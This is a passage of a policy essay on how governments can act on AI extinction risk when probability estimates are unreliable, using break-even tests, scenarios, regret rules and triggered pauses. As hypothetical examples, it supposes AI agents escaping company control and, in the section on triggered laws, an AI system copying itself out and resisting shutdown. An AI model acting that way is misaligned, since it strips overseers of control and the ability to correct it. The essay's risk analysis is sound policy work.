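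This is the best argument for acting on an untrusted figure, but for the same reason it doesn't apply to every policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and it would be reasonable to require that they also help if the risk is high.

### Explaining a measure to the people who pay for it

The break-even formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. If a government bans the open release of AI models, a company that relies on them may go out of business, while everybody shares the extra safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think such uneven losses make it even more important that officials can explain a measure. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* asks whether governments should "halt progress or divert public energy" because of risks that nobody can quantify accurately.

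An official doesn't have to defend any particular p(doom) to answer that question. She can say that a measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.14%, and explain why she thinks it is. People who believe the risk is 0.4%, 3% or 10% could all accept this explanation. Someone who believes it is one in a million couldn't, but could see which claim to challenge. The official can't offer the same explanation for a measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 6%, because many well-informed people put the risk far lower. Compensating the people who lose most would answer the complaint about unfairness, but not a complaint that the danger is imaginary.

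Narayanan and Kapoor's position on policy depends partly on a forecast. They say that if they believed machines would match human intelligence by 2040, by a stricter standard than passing exams, they would support making it a global priority to manage that change safely. An official who expects such machines could therefore share their low opinion of p(doom) and still reach a different conclusion about policy.

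### Using scenarios instead of a number

Harford doubts that people would know what to do even if they had an accurate probability. He repeats a story by the planning expert Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe maker. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles. Harford says they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

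A minister who hears that the risk of extinction is 3% still doesn't know whether to protect laboratories that make DNA, secure data centres or keep AI out of military command systems. A planner using scenarios would describe several futures, such as one where terrorists use AI to design a virus, one where AI agents escape a company's control, and one where officials gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. The planner would then look for measures that help in more than one of them.

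*We're all going to die?* bases one scenario on the relationship between governments and their armies. Rulers who fear a coup often divide the command of their forces and promote loyal officers over more able ones. This makes the army weaker but less dangerous to the ruler, and they have to keep doing it because no army becomes permanently safe. If AI is similar, governments will have to keep spending on safety, and one that spends once and then stops will lose most of the benefit.

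Scenarios can't show how much to spend, and a detailed story can seem likely just because it is easy to imagine. Planners also have to choose which futures to include, and they leave out an alien invasion because they think it is very unlikely. They can use scenarios to find promising measures, then use the break-even probability to check whether each one is worth its cost.

Both methods should also compare AI with other dangers. Harford worries that talk of AI distracts from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor's related complaint, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, is that the focus on p(doom) gets in the way of a broader approach to AI safety. A measure can pass the break-even test and still be a poor choice if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

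### Confidence as distinct from probability

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that decision-makers need to know both a probability and how much confidence to place in it. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much the estimate is likely to change when new information arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two.

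Low confidence in an estimate matters when a government can wait, learn more or change its mind. It doesn't change the break-even probability of a measure that the government must either adopt today or reject for good.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth and cost $415 trillion, and would break even if the risk were 5%. An official puts the risk at 3%, so on that estimate she should reject the measure. But a study due next year has a one in three chance of raising her estimate to 8%, and will otherwise lower it to 0.5%. If she waits for the study, she can adopt the measure if her estimate rises and reject it if her estimate falls. At 8%, the measure would be worth $249 trillion more than it cost, so before she knows the result, the study is worth a third of that, or $83 trillion. If her estimate would stay at 3% whatever the study found, the study would be worth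 nothing for this decision.

This is a strong argument for research if research can change people's minds. The 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts is discouraging, since answering one of their best questions would probably narrow the disagreement by only about 5%. Waiting for a study is also a mistake if the disaster could happen first.

### Rules for acting without a trusted figure

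Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all. The minimax regret rule selects the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. If halting a deadly technology costs $500 trillion and prevents extinction half the time, a government that fails to halt it has a regret of about $41,500 trillion in lost lives. A government that halts a harmless technology has a regret of $500 trillion. The rule therefore favours the halt, but it would do so even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. Ignoring an unreliable probability completely can produce a worse decision than using it cautiously.

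The precautionary principle comes in several versions. Under the one governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Applying this version still requires some idea of how likely the damage is, because a measure's cost-effectiveness depends on that likelihood. A stricter version would ban a technology until someone proved it safe, but nobody could prove that the ban was safe either.

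A more useful rule is to work with a range of probabilities. If a government accepts that the risk could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, it should adopt any measure that cuts the risk by a tenth for less than $33 trillion and reject any that costs more than $830 trillion. Between those amounts, the decision depends on where in the range the risk lies, so the government should look for a cheaper measure or one it can reverse.

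| Measure | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for pandemics | Still saves people from natural diseases | Makes one route to extinction harder | Yes |
| Require AI companies to report serious incidents | Helps to fix ordinary faults | May reveal a growing danger in time | Yes |
| Pause the largest training runs for six months | Delays some benefits | Helps if people use the time to make AI safer | Mostly, if the pause ends automatically |
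| Ban advanced AI worldwide | Sacrifices most of its benefits | Could remove most of the risk if every country obeys | Only with difficulty |

The first two measures are examples of Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, as described in the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand whatever goes wrong. The essay says they are probably right that the job market will still be recognisable in 2035, but expresses doubt that AI will prove to be an ordinary technology in the long run. Resilience would help against an engineered virus, but it may not be enough against a system that could outwit the people trying to contain it.

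Reversible measures are more attractive when a figure is unreliable, because a government can correct its mistake. A company that delays the release of an AI model can publish it later, but once people have downloaded the model, the company can't get every copy back. This favours caution even for someone who thinks the model is probably safe. Delay also causes permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients a new treatment would have saved. Companies or officials who benefit from a temporary rule may lobby to keep it. A fixed end date makes that harder, because supporters have to justify the rule again.

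Governments can also agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a stronger measure. For example, they could pass a law that pauses the largest training runs for six months if independent testers confirm that an AI system has copied itself out of its developer's control and resisted shutdown. If the pause would cost $10 trillion and a sceptic sees a 1% chance of the trigger, she would put the law's expected cost at only $100 billion. Someone more worried may think the trigger is likely and value the law's promise of action, so their disagreement about the future makes it possible for both to support the law.

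Such a law needs testers whom both sides trust, and a trigger defined so that companies can't easily dispute or avoid it. It also works only if a warning comes before the disaster. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly will want some of the stronger measures in place beforehand, and will need a more reliable estimate of the risk to persuade everyone else to accept them.
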